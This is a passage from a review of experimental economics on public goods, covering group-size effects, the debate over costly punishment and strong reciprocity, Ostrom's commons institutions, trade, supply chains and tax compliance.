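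The linear game leaves out part of Olson's argument. Players earn the most by free riding at every group size, so small groups have the same problem as large ones. In Olson's smallest groups, at least one member gains even from paying the whole cost alone, which in the game would require *m* to be above 1. The game can still test whether people contribute less as their number grows, but the answer depends on what the experimenter holds constant.

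### Two ways to enlarge a group

Only one of *m* and *r* can stay constant as a group grows, and which one it is matters a great deal in very large groups. The table starts with a group of four, where *r* is 2 and *m* is 0.5.

| Group size | Giver's own return on $1 if *r* stays at 2 | Total return on $1 if *m* stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 cents | $2 |
| 100 | 2 cents | $50 |
| 10 million | 0.00002 cents | $5 million |

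A constant *r* is usually the more realistic assumption for very large groups, because hardly any real contribution of a dollar produces $5 million in benefits. With *r* at 2 and ten million people, a contributor gets back two ten-millionths of each dollar given. The net cost of giving a dollar rises from 50 cents in a group of four to 98 cents in a group of 100, but it can never exceed a dollar.

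*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) found that larger groups did worse when *m* fell as the group grew, but found no effect of group size alone. Its groups had only 4 or 10 members. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) made the same comparison with groups of up to 40. It assigned 820 Americans to one-off online games in which each person had 20 tokens.

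| Group size | Average contribution with *r* at 1.6 | Average contribution with *m* at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 14.1 |
| 40 | 12.7 | 13.2 |

Only the groups of 20 with *r* at 1.6 differed significantly from the groups of four. That drop may have been chance, because if a smaller personal return had caused it, groups of 40 should have given even less. The stakes were also tiny. Each token gave a 0.05% chance of winning $2, so the whole endowment was worth 2 cents on average.

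Group size had opposite effects in two other one-off games, also played by American online workers. In a public goods game with *m* at 0.5, people contributed significantly more in groups of 40 than in groups of four. In a Prisoner's Dilemma for several players, where each could pay 10 cents to produce 30 cents for the others to share, people cooperated significantly less in groups of 11 than in pairs. The giver got nothing back at either size, so a shrinking personal return can't explain this drop. Perhaps people care less about giving ten others 3 cents each than about giving one person 30. Or pairs may differ from larger groups in general. In an earlier experiment with repeated play, pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five hardly differed.

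### Groups of 40 and 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 games in groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100, with a total of 1,908 participants. Most were students in economics classes, who had several days to make each of ten decisions and could earn up to 3 points on their final course grade. When *m* was 0.3, players in groups of 40 and 100 gave more than players in groups of 4 and 10. When *m* was 0.75, group size made no clear difference.

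The course credit makes these results hard to interpret. The researchers based it on where each student's earnings fell between the lowest and highest amounts possible in their group, and in a large group most of that range depends on what the others give. By this formula, with *m* at 0.3, contributing everything in every round reduced a student's credit by 1.3 grade points in a group of four but by only 0.07 in a group of 100. The larger groups may have given more because giving barely reduced their members' credit.

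Three groups of 40 played for cash in a single sitting and gave even more than the groups that played for credit. This counts against that explanation, although one of the three consisted of people who had already played in the other two. Missed rounds may account for some of the difference between cash and credit, because anyone who failed to log on to a credit game was recorded as giving nothing. In groups of 100, 35% to 45% of students missed each of the later rounds, about the same as the share recorded as giving nothing at the end.

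The large groups also had very productive funds. With 100 players and *m* at 0.3, each token contributed produced 30 for the group as a whole. When Isaac and colleagues lowered *m* to 0.03 in groups of 40, each token produced only 1.2, and contributions fell sharply over the ten rounds, reaching zero in the one such group that played for cash.

### When each person's return is very small

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, studied low values of *m* more thoroughly. They connected four German laboratories so that up to 100 students could play at once. In each of ten rounds, every student had €1.20 to keep or contribute. Eight groups played each version of the game.

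| Players | *m* | *r* | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 42% | 13% | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 26% | 3% | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 32% | 4% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 39% | 8% | 23% |

Weimann and his co-authors conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups. Even with *m* at 0.02, students initially contributed a quarter to a third of their money. Groups of 100 with *m* at 0.04 gave about as much as groups of eight with *m* at 0.25, and the difference was not statistically significant.

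But those groups of 100 also had twice the multiplier. When *r* was 2 at both sizes, groups of 100 gave half as much as groups of eight, a significant difference. At least in the early rounds, the experiment contradicts Olson's claim that very large groups provide nothing. It supports his claim that they fall further short than small ones, provided that *r* stays the same.

Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute when they can easily see that everyone would gain if all cooperated. They measure this by how far *m* exceeds 1/*n*, the minimum for a social dilemma:

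gap = *m* − 1/*n* = (*r* − 1)/*n*

They tested the idea with eight more versions of the game, bringing the total to 5,160 participants. Contributions rose with the gap, quickly at first and then more slowly. Groups of 20 with *m* at 0.06 and groups of 100 with *m* at 0.02 both have a gap of 0.01, and they contributed 12% and 13% respectively.

The gap may reflect how quickly players learn rather than how obvious the benefits are. According to Burton-Chellew and West, players with more influence over their own earnings learn faster to stop contributing. By their formula, this influence was about 45% in each of the three versions with the lowest contributions and 16% in the version with the highest. But learning can't explain the whole gap, because contributions already varied from 25% to 42% in the first round, before players had any earnings to learn from.

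### One thousand players

If the gap determines how much people give, contributions should be low in very large groups with an ordinary multiplier, because (*r* − 1)/*n* shrinks towards zero. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) tests this with far more players, using 100 Spanish volunteers recruited for one group and about 1,000 for another. Everyone played online for 14 days, deciding once a day how many of 10 points to contribute. The researchers set *m* at 0.1 in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger, which kept *r* at 10 in both.

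Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. They started close to half the endowment, rose slightly for a few days and then declined, more slowly than in most small-group experiments. Random samples of 100 people from the larger group showed the same pattern.

This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on the gap, which was 0.09 in the smaller group and 0.009 in the larger. The best-fitting equation from the German experiments predicts average contributions of about 29% in the smaller group and 13% in the larger. A constant multiplier fits the Spanish result better, but not the German one, in which groups of 8 and 100 had the same *r* but gave different amounts. Isaac and colleagues described the effects of group size and *m* as a "subtle interaction", and no simple formula yet accounts for all the results.

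The Spanish comparison is also less precise than one might expect with 1,000 participants. It had only one group of each size with this design, and members of a group respond to the same feedback, so their choices are not independent. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of group size. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, point out that researchers who compare group sizes often run the groups on different dates or with different populations. In the Spanish study, the smaller group played in March 2017 and the larger one in April and May.

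### What players see of the others

No player can follow 999 other people, so the experimenter has to summarise what they did. Both groups saw only the average contribution. Pereda and colleagues ran four more groups of about 100 to test whether the form of the summary matters. Two saw how many people had chosen each amount but not the average, and the other two saw both.

| Information about the others | Typical contributions |
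|---|---|
| Average only | Clustered around the average |
| Number choosing each amount | Mostly all or nothing by the sixth day |
| Both | Mostly 60% to 80% of the endowment, but less in one of the two groups |

The information was nearly the same, since anyone who knew how many people had chosen each amount could work out the average, but its presentation changed how people behaved. The researchers suspect herding, meaning that people copy a common choice. A player who sees the full list can copy the many people who gave 10, or those who gave nothing, but a player who sees only an average of 5 can't tell that so many gave 10.

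Groups with similar average contributions can therefore cooperate in very different ways. In one group most people give a moderate amount, while in another about half contribute and the rest give little or nothing. The second pattern may be less stable if the contributors come to resent it, and the number of people giving everything did fall towards the end.

### From a thousand people to millions

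A group of 1,000 can arguably stand in for a much larger one. With *r* at 10, a person who gives a point loses 0.9 points in a group of 100, 0.99 in a group of 1,000 and almost exactly 1 in a group of ten million. Individual contributions are also already too small to notice in a group of 1,000. If one person switches from giving everything to giving nothing, the average falls by 0.01 points out of 10. People still gave under those conditions, so their giving can't have depended on anyone noticing. Adding more people would change little about how much givers lose or how noticeable their contributions are.

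The other conditions of the experiment are harder to extend to a country. Each point contributed produced ten points of benefits, and presumably few public projects are that productive. Participants earned about €5 from their decisions over two weeks, which suggests that giving everything cost them roughly 7 or 8 cents a day. The German students had more to lose, over €1.15 a round, and their contributions benefited the group less. In groups of 100, their contributions fell to between 4% and 8% by the tenth round.

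Every participant in the Spanish experiment also received accurate information about the others and a reminder to decide each day. Taxpayers seldom have such information about each other, and what they hear may be wrong. If a change as small as replacing an average with a list can alter contributions this much, a prediction for millions of people would need to specify what they know about each other.

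Results may also differ when people play for longer. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model a repeated game in which members are sometimes unable to contribute. In their model, adding members strengthens the incentive to cooperate in fairly small groups but weakens it in large ones, where free riding becomes the more important effect. An experiment that compares two group sizes could therefore find that cooperation rises, falls or stays the same, depending on which sizes it compares.

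In a second study with 1,132 people, Wu and colleagues found that punishment and the chance to attract partners through a good reputation both raised contributions in groups of 4, 20 and 40 when *r* was held constant. However, these were one-off games, so participants didn't have to keep track of up to 39 others over time.

### Local and global goods

Large populations usually contain smaller groups with their own public goods, so a person who is willing to contribute must choose between, say, a neighbourhood park and a national one. In *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, Kitakaji and Inaba (2026) studied this choice with 120 Japanese students in groups of six, each divided into two local groups of three.

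In each of 20 rounds, each student chose how many of 40 points to keep, give to a local fund or give to a global fund. The experimenters doubled the local fund and shared it among three of the group's six members, so each point returned two thirds of a point to the giver. They tripled the global fund and shared it among all six, so each point returned half a point. Giving to the global fund therefore raised the group's total earnings the most, even though the giver got less back. In half of the groups, students could also spend points to punish any of the other five, and each point spent took three from the target.

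| Where students put their points | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 53% | 25% |
| Local fund | 26% | 31% |
| Global fund | 21% | 44% |

Punishment mainly increased global contributions. The rise in local contributions was not statistically significant. Students punished members of the other local group about as much as members of their own, and they punished low global contributions the most. Some groups moved towards the global fund, but others moved towards the local one.

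By these averages, the extra contributions added about 20 points per person in each round, and punishment destroyed about 11. The difference in net earnings was not statistically significant, but there were only ten groups in each condition. In an earlier experiment with local and global goods, Otten and colleagues found that punishment didn't increase cooperation unless participants had already played a standard public goods game. They attributed this to disagreement about which good people should support.

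Kitakaji and Inaba acknowledge that their students knew exactly what members of the other local group had done, while people in real societies often lack this information. The global group was also tiny, so a student who moved a point from the local fund to the global one lost only a sixth of a point. If a million people had shared the global fund with the same multiplier, the student would have lost almost two thirds of a point.

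## Whether laboratory behaviour predicts behaviour outside it

Players in some laboratory games can fine one another anonymously by pressing a button. Villagers who share a pasture can't do that, but they can gossip about a neighbour, refuse to lend him a plough or complain about him at a meeting. Experimenters leave out most of these options so that they can tell what players are responding to, but this makes it harder to know whether people who contribute or punish in a laboratory would also do so outside it.

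The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Reciprocity* (2012), distinguishes a narrow reading of punishment experiments, on which they measure dispositions such as how much people will pay to act on their anger at a free rider, from a wide reading, on which they reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in real life. Guala accepts the narrow reading and thinks nobody disputes it. Researchers who attribute contributions to misunderstanding, however, would dispute a similar reading of the contribution stage. Guala considers the wide reading little more than a conjecture. Its supporters have included Fehr and Gächter, who wrote in 2000 that punishing free riders also matters in real life, and others who used the wide reading to explain why hunter-gatherers share food.

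### The case against the wide reading

Guala's argument has four premises:

1. An experiment establishes what people do under its own rules. Extending the result requires evidence from situations where people have all their usual options.
2. The claim in question is that individuals sustain cooperation by punishing free riders on their own initiative, at a net material cost to themselves. Showing that societies punish people is not enough.
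3. In small societies without a government, people deal with free riders in ways that cost the punisher little or nothing.
4. Communities that have managed shared resources for generations have built institutions that make punishing cheap, or even profitable.

He concludes there is no evidence that uncoordinated, costly punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. This is weaker than claiming that it never does.

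Running the game in a remote village changes the players but keeps the experimenter's rules, so it doesn't show whether people behave the same way outside the experiment. Those rules usually let players express displeasure only through fines, and prevent anyone who is fined from retaliating. When Nikiforakis let players retaliate, cooperation broke down.

Guala also distinguishes two costs of punishment. Punishment has an absolute cost if the punisher loses more by punishing than they gain from the target's better behaviour. It has a relative cost if the punisher ends up with less than second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. This can happen even when the punisher gains overall. If the whole group shares the cost equally, the relative cost disappears.

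### How small societies treat free riders

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded how the Ju/'hoansi of Botswana criticise and punish one another. According to Guala, only 2% of her 171 episodes involved a physical confrontation, and none led to serious injury. Wiessner estimated that 8% had bad consequences for the punishers, counting broken friendships and the loss of a member whom the group had driven out. None of the cases that turned out badly concerned sharing or economic free riding. People mostly ignored shirkers. When another anthropologist asked the Hadza of Tanzania what they do about someone lazy or stingy, they most often said they move away from that person.

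Guala's most detailed example comes from Colin Turnbull's account of the Mbuti of central Congo. The Mbuti hunt by stringing nets in an arc while the women drive animals towards the nets. A man named Cephu, who had a poor position at the edge, secretly set up his net in front of the others and caught the first animal to flee. The others mocked him and called a meeting. When he claimed a chief's right to a better place, another headman suggested he was free to leave. Cephu's few families could not hunt on their own, so he apologised, and the group took all his meat.

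Cephu lost a lot, but nobody had to confront him alone, and the people who punished him ate the food they took as a fine. In the usual experiment, nobody receives the fine, and the punisher pays to impose it. One of the hunters later brought Cephu's family some food, which further limited the damage.

Individuals in such societies do sometimes take violent revenge, but mostly over sex, and these fights can split the group rather than hold it together. Guala therefore thinks small societies have more trouble restraining punishers than finding them, which is the reverse of the second-order free-rider problem.

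Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has measured what punishers lose and later regain, for example through a better reputation. Strong reciprocity would also matter more among strangers. Small societies are a poor test of it, as Guala admits, because their members deal with each other for years and weak reciprocity could sustain their cooperation.

Gossip and exclusion may also have more drawbacks than they seem to. In a commentary on Guala's article, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing point out that an outcast may turn to crime, and that excluding one person can upset relationships throughout a group. They observe that students working on a joint project rarely report a member who does nothing, although telling the professor would apparently do them no harm. If punishment had as few drawbacks as Guala suggests, people should be less reluctant to use it.

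### Villages that paid their guards

For larger communities, Guala relies on Marco Casari's study of more than 200 villages in Trentino, northern Italy. From about 1200 until Napoleon abolished the system around 1800, many of these villages adopted written charters to protect their common pastures from overuse.

The charters supplied the conditions that weak reciprocity needs. Villagers could not sell their grazing rights, and newcomers needed the consent of more than a simple majority. Families passed the rights to their heirs, so they had reason to care about the pasture's long-term condition. Compulsory meetings spread information, and a local court settled disputes. Guards kept a third of each fine they imposed, and villagers who reported an offence were rewarded, so people could profit from enforcing the rules.

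Guards collected most fines from trespassers and few from members. The members may have obeyed, or their neighbours may have dealt with them informally. Villages that were small or hard to reach were less likely to adopt a charter, which fits Guala's view that communities build such institutions where informal control is difficult.

People still had to set up the system, which was itself a public good. Guala thinks strong reciprocity may help explain why people do this, because those angry at free riders may support an institution that punishes them.

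### If the threat works, nobody has to punish

The journal published Guala's article with more than twenty commentaries. Several critics argue that costly punishment is likely to be rare wherever the threat of it is effective. Gintis and Fehr compare such punishment to tax enforcement, which affects the behaviour of many Americans who never receive a penalty.

Gächter supports this with details from the 50-round experiment he ran with Renner and Sefton. Its 17 groups of three had 5,100 opportunities to punish and used 493 (about 10%). Players used 14% of their opportunities in the first half of the game but 5% in the second, when contributions averaged 17.6 of 20 tokens. In the group with the median level of cooperation, nobody punished anyone after round 18, and everyone contributed all their tokens. Someone who started watching that group in round 30 would have seen no punishment and might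 have concluded that it didn't matter.

Guala replies that strong reciprocity theorists used to report costly punishment as an established fact, and now say we shouldn't expect to see it. He calls this a "heads I win, tails you lose" argument. He also points out that Gächter's players stayed in the same groups for 50 rounds, so they could have punished to influence one another's later behaviour. In the last round, contributions fell, punishment rose, and earnings dropped to the level of groups that could not punish.

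The rarity of punishment isn't evidence for or against the wide reading. In his commentary, Tim Johnson observes that a researcher needs to change whether people expect punishment and then see whether they behave differently. He thinks Gerber and colleagues did this in 2008, when they told randomly chosen American citizens that their voting records would be sent to other citizens after an election. Turnout among these people was about 8 percentage points, or 27%, higher than in the control group. Guala accepts that this shows people care about their reputations, but it doesn't show that anybody would give something up to punish a non-voter, since a neighbour can think less of someone without any sacrifice.

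In a more direct test, Nikiforakis and Loukas Balafoutas staged 300 norm violations at a central underground station in Athens. The violations were littering and standing on the left of an escalator, where people expect to walk. Bystanders punished 19.3% of the escalator violations but only 4% of the littering, although the norm against littering was better established. In a questionnaire, people said they feared retaliation and expected it more from litterers. Someone blocked on an escalator also has a selfish reason to complain, so the littering figure is probably the better measure of public-spirited punishment.

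Strangers therefore punish each other in ordinary life, but not often. Nikiforakis suggests that even a small risk of punishment may deter some people. But the experiment didn't measure how many people would litter if nobody ever objected, and he doubts that such rare punishment can explain why so many obey the norm. Some may have learned as children not to litter.

### Executioners and raiders

Other critics say that anthropologists have already observed costly punishment. Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson cite the Aranda of central Australia, whose elders sentenced wrongdoers to death and sent young men to kill them. In two cases, relatives of the executed person killed the young men in return. Among the Turkana, African herders without a central government, a man who shows cowardice in war can expect a beating from men of his own age group, including men his cowardice did not harm.

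Guala objects that nobody has compared the risks these people took when they punished with what they gained, such as prestige. He also objects that the community decided on the punishment in each case, which spreads the burden of punishing and makes the punishment seem legitimate.

Severe punishments also don't seem to be mainly a response to free riding. In another commentary, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm reports on 50 foraging societies, 24 of which had recorded executions. Malicious sorcery was a reason in 11 societies and repeated murder in five. Only one society had executed someone for cheating over meat, and only one for theft. In a smaller sample of ten societies, six had a close relative of the condemned person carry out the execution, so that no other relative would take revenge. The records are incomplete, partly because colonial governments treated executions as murder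 and people kept quiet about them.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Bowles and his co-authors say that strong reciprocity never required punishment to be uncoordinated or to involve a large loss for the punisher. Any net loss is enough, and in their own model people punish only when others join them. Guala replies that players in nearly all the experiments decided separately whether to punish. If group decisions count as strong reciprocity, the Aranda and Turkana are better evidence for it. But the standard game, in which players fine each other without consultation, would then be a poor model of how they punish.

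### Why weak reciprocity isn't enough

Casari, whose research on the charters Guala relies on, argues that self-interest can't explain the experiments, because people punish even in games they play only once, when they can't gain from it. In an experiment by Camera and Casari, four people met repeatedly in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. A selfish group could have sustained cooperation by agreeing that everyone would stop cooperating after a single defection. Instead, when one player in a pair cooperated and the other defected, the cooperator paid to punish the defector more than half the time.

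Guala accepts that strong reciprocity is a real motive. He disputes only the claim that people sustain cooperation by acting on it through uncoordinated punishment. A motive can be common without being useful, just as angry drivers who shout at each other may do nothing for road safety.

Henrich and Chudek accept more of Guala's position than most of his critics do. They agree that small societies don't maintain their norms through costly punishment by individuals acting on their own. In games run in 24 such societies, people from communities of fewer than about 50 punished little or not at all, while people from larger communities punished more. The readiness to punish may therefore come from living in larger societies rather than from the small bands in which humans evolved. But these results also come from games, so they don't show how often people in the larger communities accept a loss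 to punish a neighbour in everyday life.

### Players who recognise the game

Before players can respond to an unfamiliar game, they have to decide what kind of situation it is. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran a public goods game among the Orma, herders in Kenya, they called it "the *harambee* game", after the collections in which households contribute to something the village needs, such as a school. They gave 58% of their money on average.

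The Orma's contribution rate of 58% might measure how cooperative they are in general, or only how they behave at a *harambee*, a community collection for a project such as a school. An Orma who gives generously because the game resembles a school collection may give nothing towards a good that has no such custom. These habits could help the game predict behaviour in the institution it resembles, while making it less useful for predicting behaviour elsewhere.

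Binmore and others use this idea to defend weak reciprocity, and add that players would abandon such habits with enough practice. Guala rejects this argument as it stands, although it would help his case. Punishment has persisted for 50 rounds in the laboratory, and players behave differently in one-off and repeated games, so they evidently notice the difference. Nobody can test the claim that players would stop punishing after thousands of rounds.

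Where the money comes from may also matter. Güney and Newell point out that experimenters usually give players their endowment, while most people have to work for what they contribute in real life. In an experiment where one person decided how to divide money with another, most people who had earned the money gave away little or nothing. This suggests that contributions from a free endowment could overstate what people would give from their wages, although the experiment wasn't a public goods game.

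### Comparing the same people in both settings

A more direct approach is to measure people's behaviour in a game and test whether it predicts what they do elsewhere. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld did this with 49 groups of Bale Oromo herders who managed forests together in Ethiopia (*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, 2010). They used an experiment to identify conditional cooperators, who made up a little over a third of participants, and a survey to measure how much members monitored the forest.

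Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their trees more successfully, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences between groups. These groups also monitored more, which suggests how conditional cooperation could help. People who will cooperate only if others do have a reason to check that others are cooperating.

The researchers did not assign cooperative people to groups at random, so members of well-run groups may instead have learned to trust each other and then cooperated in the game. A later study by Rustagi, *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, rules out some other explanations by comparing types of tree. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers, so restrictions on grazing should help only the broadleaf trees. Rustagi found that only broadleaf trees benefited, and that the species cattle damage most benefited most. If the successful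 groups had better soil, their conifers should presumably have done better too.

Rustagi attributes the benefits to civic-minded members who deterred free riders and made others more optimistic about cooperation by enforcing the rules. He concludes that success requires both formal rules and people willing to uphold them. This supports a version of strong reciprocity in which people enforce an institution's rules rather than just punishing whomever they please.

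Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied Brazilian fishers who catch shrimp in plastic traps. Each fisher cuts holes in his own traps. Larger holes let young shrimp escape and grow, which benefits everyone who fishes there, while smaller ones increase the fisher's own catch. According to Bowles and his co-authors, fishers who contributed more in a public goods game also cut substantially larger holes. Hole size is a particularly good measure because the fishers chose it as part of their work, without an experimenter asking them to be generous.

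In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had the same people play several games and then face real requests for help or money. They also asked participants about their past behaviour. Choices in the games poorly explained both how people responded to the requests and what they reported about their past. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies, in which many of the associations between game choices and behaviour outside the games were weak or absent.

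These findings may be compatible. The Ethiopian and Brazilian games closely resembled a problem that the players faced every working day, and the researchers measured the results of many decisions. By contrast, whether someone helps a stranger on one occasion depends on more than kindness, such as whether they are in a hurry. The Ethiopian study also compared groups, which averages out many individual quirks. On this evidence, a public goods game may help predict how a group will manage a shared forest, but it is a poor way to predict whether a particular player will be generous to a stranger.

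### What successful groups add to the game

Elinor Ostrom compared many communities that manage their own fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems. Those that lasted tended to have stable membership, rules that kept outsiders away, monitoring, ways to settle disputes and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. A basic public goods game has a fixed group and perfect information about contributions, but its players can't make rules or discuss an offence.

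Ostrom's commentary on Guala explains how graduated sanctions work. Someone who breaks a rule first receives a gentle reminder, perhaps twice. If shame doesn't work, the penalties become more expensive, and the last may be severe. A mild first response does little harm if the offence was a mistake or the accusation was wrong. It also shows the offender that people are watching, and the threat of harsher penalties gives the offender a reason to heed it.

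Monitoring can take almost no effort if the rules are well designed. In the Turkish fishery at Alanya, which W. G. Runciman cites from Ostrom's work, fishers draw lots for their locations at the start of each season and leave the list with the mayor and the local police. A fisher who finds someone else in his place discovers the cheating just by going to work, and he has a selfish reason to object. The fishers usually settle disputes in the coffeehouse, but they are willing to use force if necessary.

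Because the community assigns each location to one fisher, much of the benefit of enforcement is private, whereas punishing a free rider in a public goods game benefits everyone. According to Guala, Ostrom emphasises the cost of setting up an institution, while strong reciprocity models emphasise the continuing cost of inflicting punishment.

Ostrom had seen people punish each other in the field before she, Roy Gardner and James Walker tested punishment in the laboratory in 1992. Their players fined each other too much and often fined the most cooperative members, apparently in what the researchers called "blind revenge". This puzzled the researchers, who had found few such cases in the field. When they let players talk and choose their own rules, the groups that did so rarely fined anyone, and their net earnings came very close to the maximum.

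## What the game leaves out of modern societies

The communities Ostrom studied each shared a resource, so a game about a common fund suited them fairly well. People in a large city also share roads, sewers and clean air, but they buy their food and clothes from strangers, and many pay for the roads through taxes deducted from their wages. In the basic public goods game, players can't trade and nobody can make them contribute. They all start with the same money, belong to only one group, and play under rules they didn't choose.

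### Trade between strangers

*Cooperation in large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2021) distinguishes collective action, which includes providing public goods, from the exchange of private goods. Exchange is also a social dilemma, because one side usually has to hand over goods or money first and may get nothing back, and the seller knows more than the buyer about the goods' quality.

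Suppose a merchant pays 100 coins in advance for cloth that is worth 130 to him and costs the seller 80 to supply. If the seller delivers the cloth, the merchant gains 30 and the seller 20. If the seller sends nothing, the seller gains 100 and the merchant loses 100. A merchant who expects this won't pay, and both miss the gains from trade. The seller could also cheat less obviously by sending inferior cloth that costs 50 to supply, and the merchant might not notice for months.

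The public goods game captures the temptation to cheat in trade but leaves out the remedy that traders use most. If both sides of an exchange can cheat, for instance because they post their parcels at the same time, the exchange is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so is the linear public goods game with two players. But a cheated merchant can stop buying from the cheat and still trade with everyone else, whereas contributors to a public good can't shut out a free rider.

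The seller in the example gains an extra 80 coins by cheating but loses the 20 coins each later sale would have earned. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if cheating would lose the seller more than four later sales, and two strangers may never trade that often. But if other merchants hear about the fraud, the seller could lose sales to all of them.

Powers and his co-authors give three examples of arrangements that spread this information. Under the medieval Law Merchant, a system of private courts for long-distance trade in Europe, merchants could register a complaint against a cheat and pay to find out whether a possible partner had disputes on record. The courts had no state power to punish anyone, but merchants with bad records lost business. Credit reference agencies do a similar job today, with state enforcement against defaulters as a last resort. On online auction sites such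 as eBay, ratings help buyers choose sellers, much as gossip helps villagers decide whom to trust. Powers and his co-authors don't estimate how much cheating each arrangement prevented.

Keeping such records creates its own free-rider problem. A buyer who spends ten minutes describing a bad seller mainly helps later buyers. The Law Merchant charged for information, which made its records a club good. Its rules also made it worthwhile for even selfish merchants to report cheats and ask about partners. Anyone can read online reviews without paying or writing one. People who write them therefore contribute to a public good, and the game may model review writing better than it models the sales themselves.

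### Work divided along a chain

Trade lets people specialise, so many products pass through a series of firms that do different jobs. Industrial waste in Japan goes through five stages of treatment, and at each stage a company pays the next one to take the waste. Any of them can keep the money and dump the waste illegally, which harms all the companies in the chain.

*The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional linear division of labour* (Nirjhor and Nakamaru, 2023) turns this into a general model. Each company receives a benefit from the previous one and then decides whether to do its job at a cost *x*. If any company doesn't, the chain stops and every company loses *g*. When *g* is smaller than *x*, a company saves money by shirking even if all the others do their jobs.

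The chain resembles a threshold game that needs every member, because nobody else can do a missing job, whereas in the linear game one player can make up for another's missing contribution by giving more. Raising *m* in the linear game also makes contributing less costly, but a larger benefit gives a company in the chain no extra reason to do its job, because the company has already received that benefit when it decides whether to work.

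Nirjhor and Nakamaru compare a fine on the company that shirked, if inspectors catch it, with a fine on the first company whenever the chain fails, whoever was responsible. Japan uses the second kind against illegal dumping. Suppose each job costs 2, a breakdown costs every company 1, and the fine is 5. If the other companies nearly always do their jobs, a fine on the shirker deters shirking when the chance of detection is above 20%, because the expected fine plus the damage then exceeds the cost of the job. If later companies hardly ever do their jobs, the first company can't prevent the breakdown by working, so the fine alone has to deter it, and the chance of detection must be above 40%. Enforcement that is strong enough to keep companies doing their jobs may therefore be too weak to get them to start when most are shirking.

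Fining the first company avoids the need to identify the culprit, but it doesn't change anyone else's incentives, so with these numbers each later company still saves 1 by shirking. The first company could respond by choosing its partners more carefully, but the model pairs companies at random. In *The evolution of cooperation in the unidirectional division of labour on a tree network*, also from 2023, Nirjhor and Nakamaru extend the analysis to branching supply chains and to governments in which orders pass down through departments. Both articles are purely theoretical and don't measure how often real chains fail for these reasons.

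### Contributions that people can't refuse

A player in the basic game can always keep every token. According to *From the lab to the field*, a 2016 review of tax experiments, most employees have no such choice about the tax on their wages, because employers deduct it before paying them.

Economists usually model tax evasion as a gamble. If people who are caught must pay the tax they owe plus a fine of the same amount, hiding €1,000 of tax saves €1,000 when it goes undetected and costs an extra €1,000 when it is detected. Evasion therefore pays on average if the chance of detection is below 50%. (The taxpayer's own share of what the tax pays for doesn't affect this calculation, because *m* is practically zero in a country of millions.) *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) notes that tax authorities audit far too few people to explain how much tax people pay. Taxpayers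 may be extremely afraid of small risks, or they may be unwilling or unable to cheat.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested the last two explanations on more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

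The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or others had reported directly to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that nobody else had reported. Most income was reported by third parties, so evasion was modest overall. The letters made people declare more of their other income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was hardly any left to declare. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) summarises the conclusion that low evasion in rich countries is due more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

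This also explains why a low audit rate can understate the chance of being caught. When the authority can compare a tax return with an employer's report, it will almost certainly detect a false wage without auditing anyone. Third parties often have their own reasons to report. A firm that wants to deduct the cost of its supplies has to declare what it bought, which reveals its supplier's sales. But a householder who pays a plumber in cash usually has nothing to deduct and may prefer a discount.

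### Willingness to pay tax

The Danish results don't rule out moral motives. Self-employed people may feel differently about tax than employees do, and evasion was far from total even on income that nobody else reported. *From the lab to the field* argues that compliance is too high for coercion alone to explain.

Economists call the other reasons for paying "tax morale". In a 2014 review, Luttmer and Singhal sorted them into five kinds: a sense of duty, reciprocity towards the state, the influence of other people, long-standing culture, and mistakes or other departures from careful self-interest. The last kind includes paying because one greatly overestimates the chance of an audit, so some tax morale has nothing to do with willingness to contribute.

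Tax enforcement may depend on most people paying. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, points out that the American and British tax authorities could not prosecute everyone if evasion became widespread. Suppose an authority can identify evaders but prosecute only 1,000 of them a year. With 1,500 evaders, each has a 67% chance of prosecution, and under the fine described above, evading costs more on average than paying the tax. With 20,000 evaders, the chance falls to 5%, and evading costs less. Selfish taxpayers would therefore behave like conditional cooperators, paying when they expect others to pay.

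Many governments have tried to raise tax morale by letter. Antinyan and Asatryan combined the results of up to 71 such interventions. Only about a quarter of the taxpayers complied without a message, presumably because many trials targeted people who were already late. A simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral message raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a warning about audits or penalties raised it by another 3.2. Messages saying that taxes pay for public goods did no better than other moral messages, such as telling people that most others had paid. On average, the effects disappeared after a couple of months.

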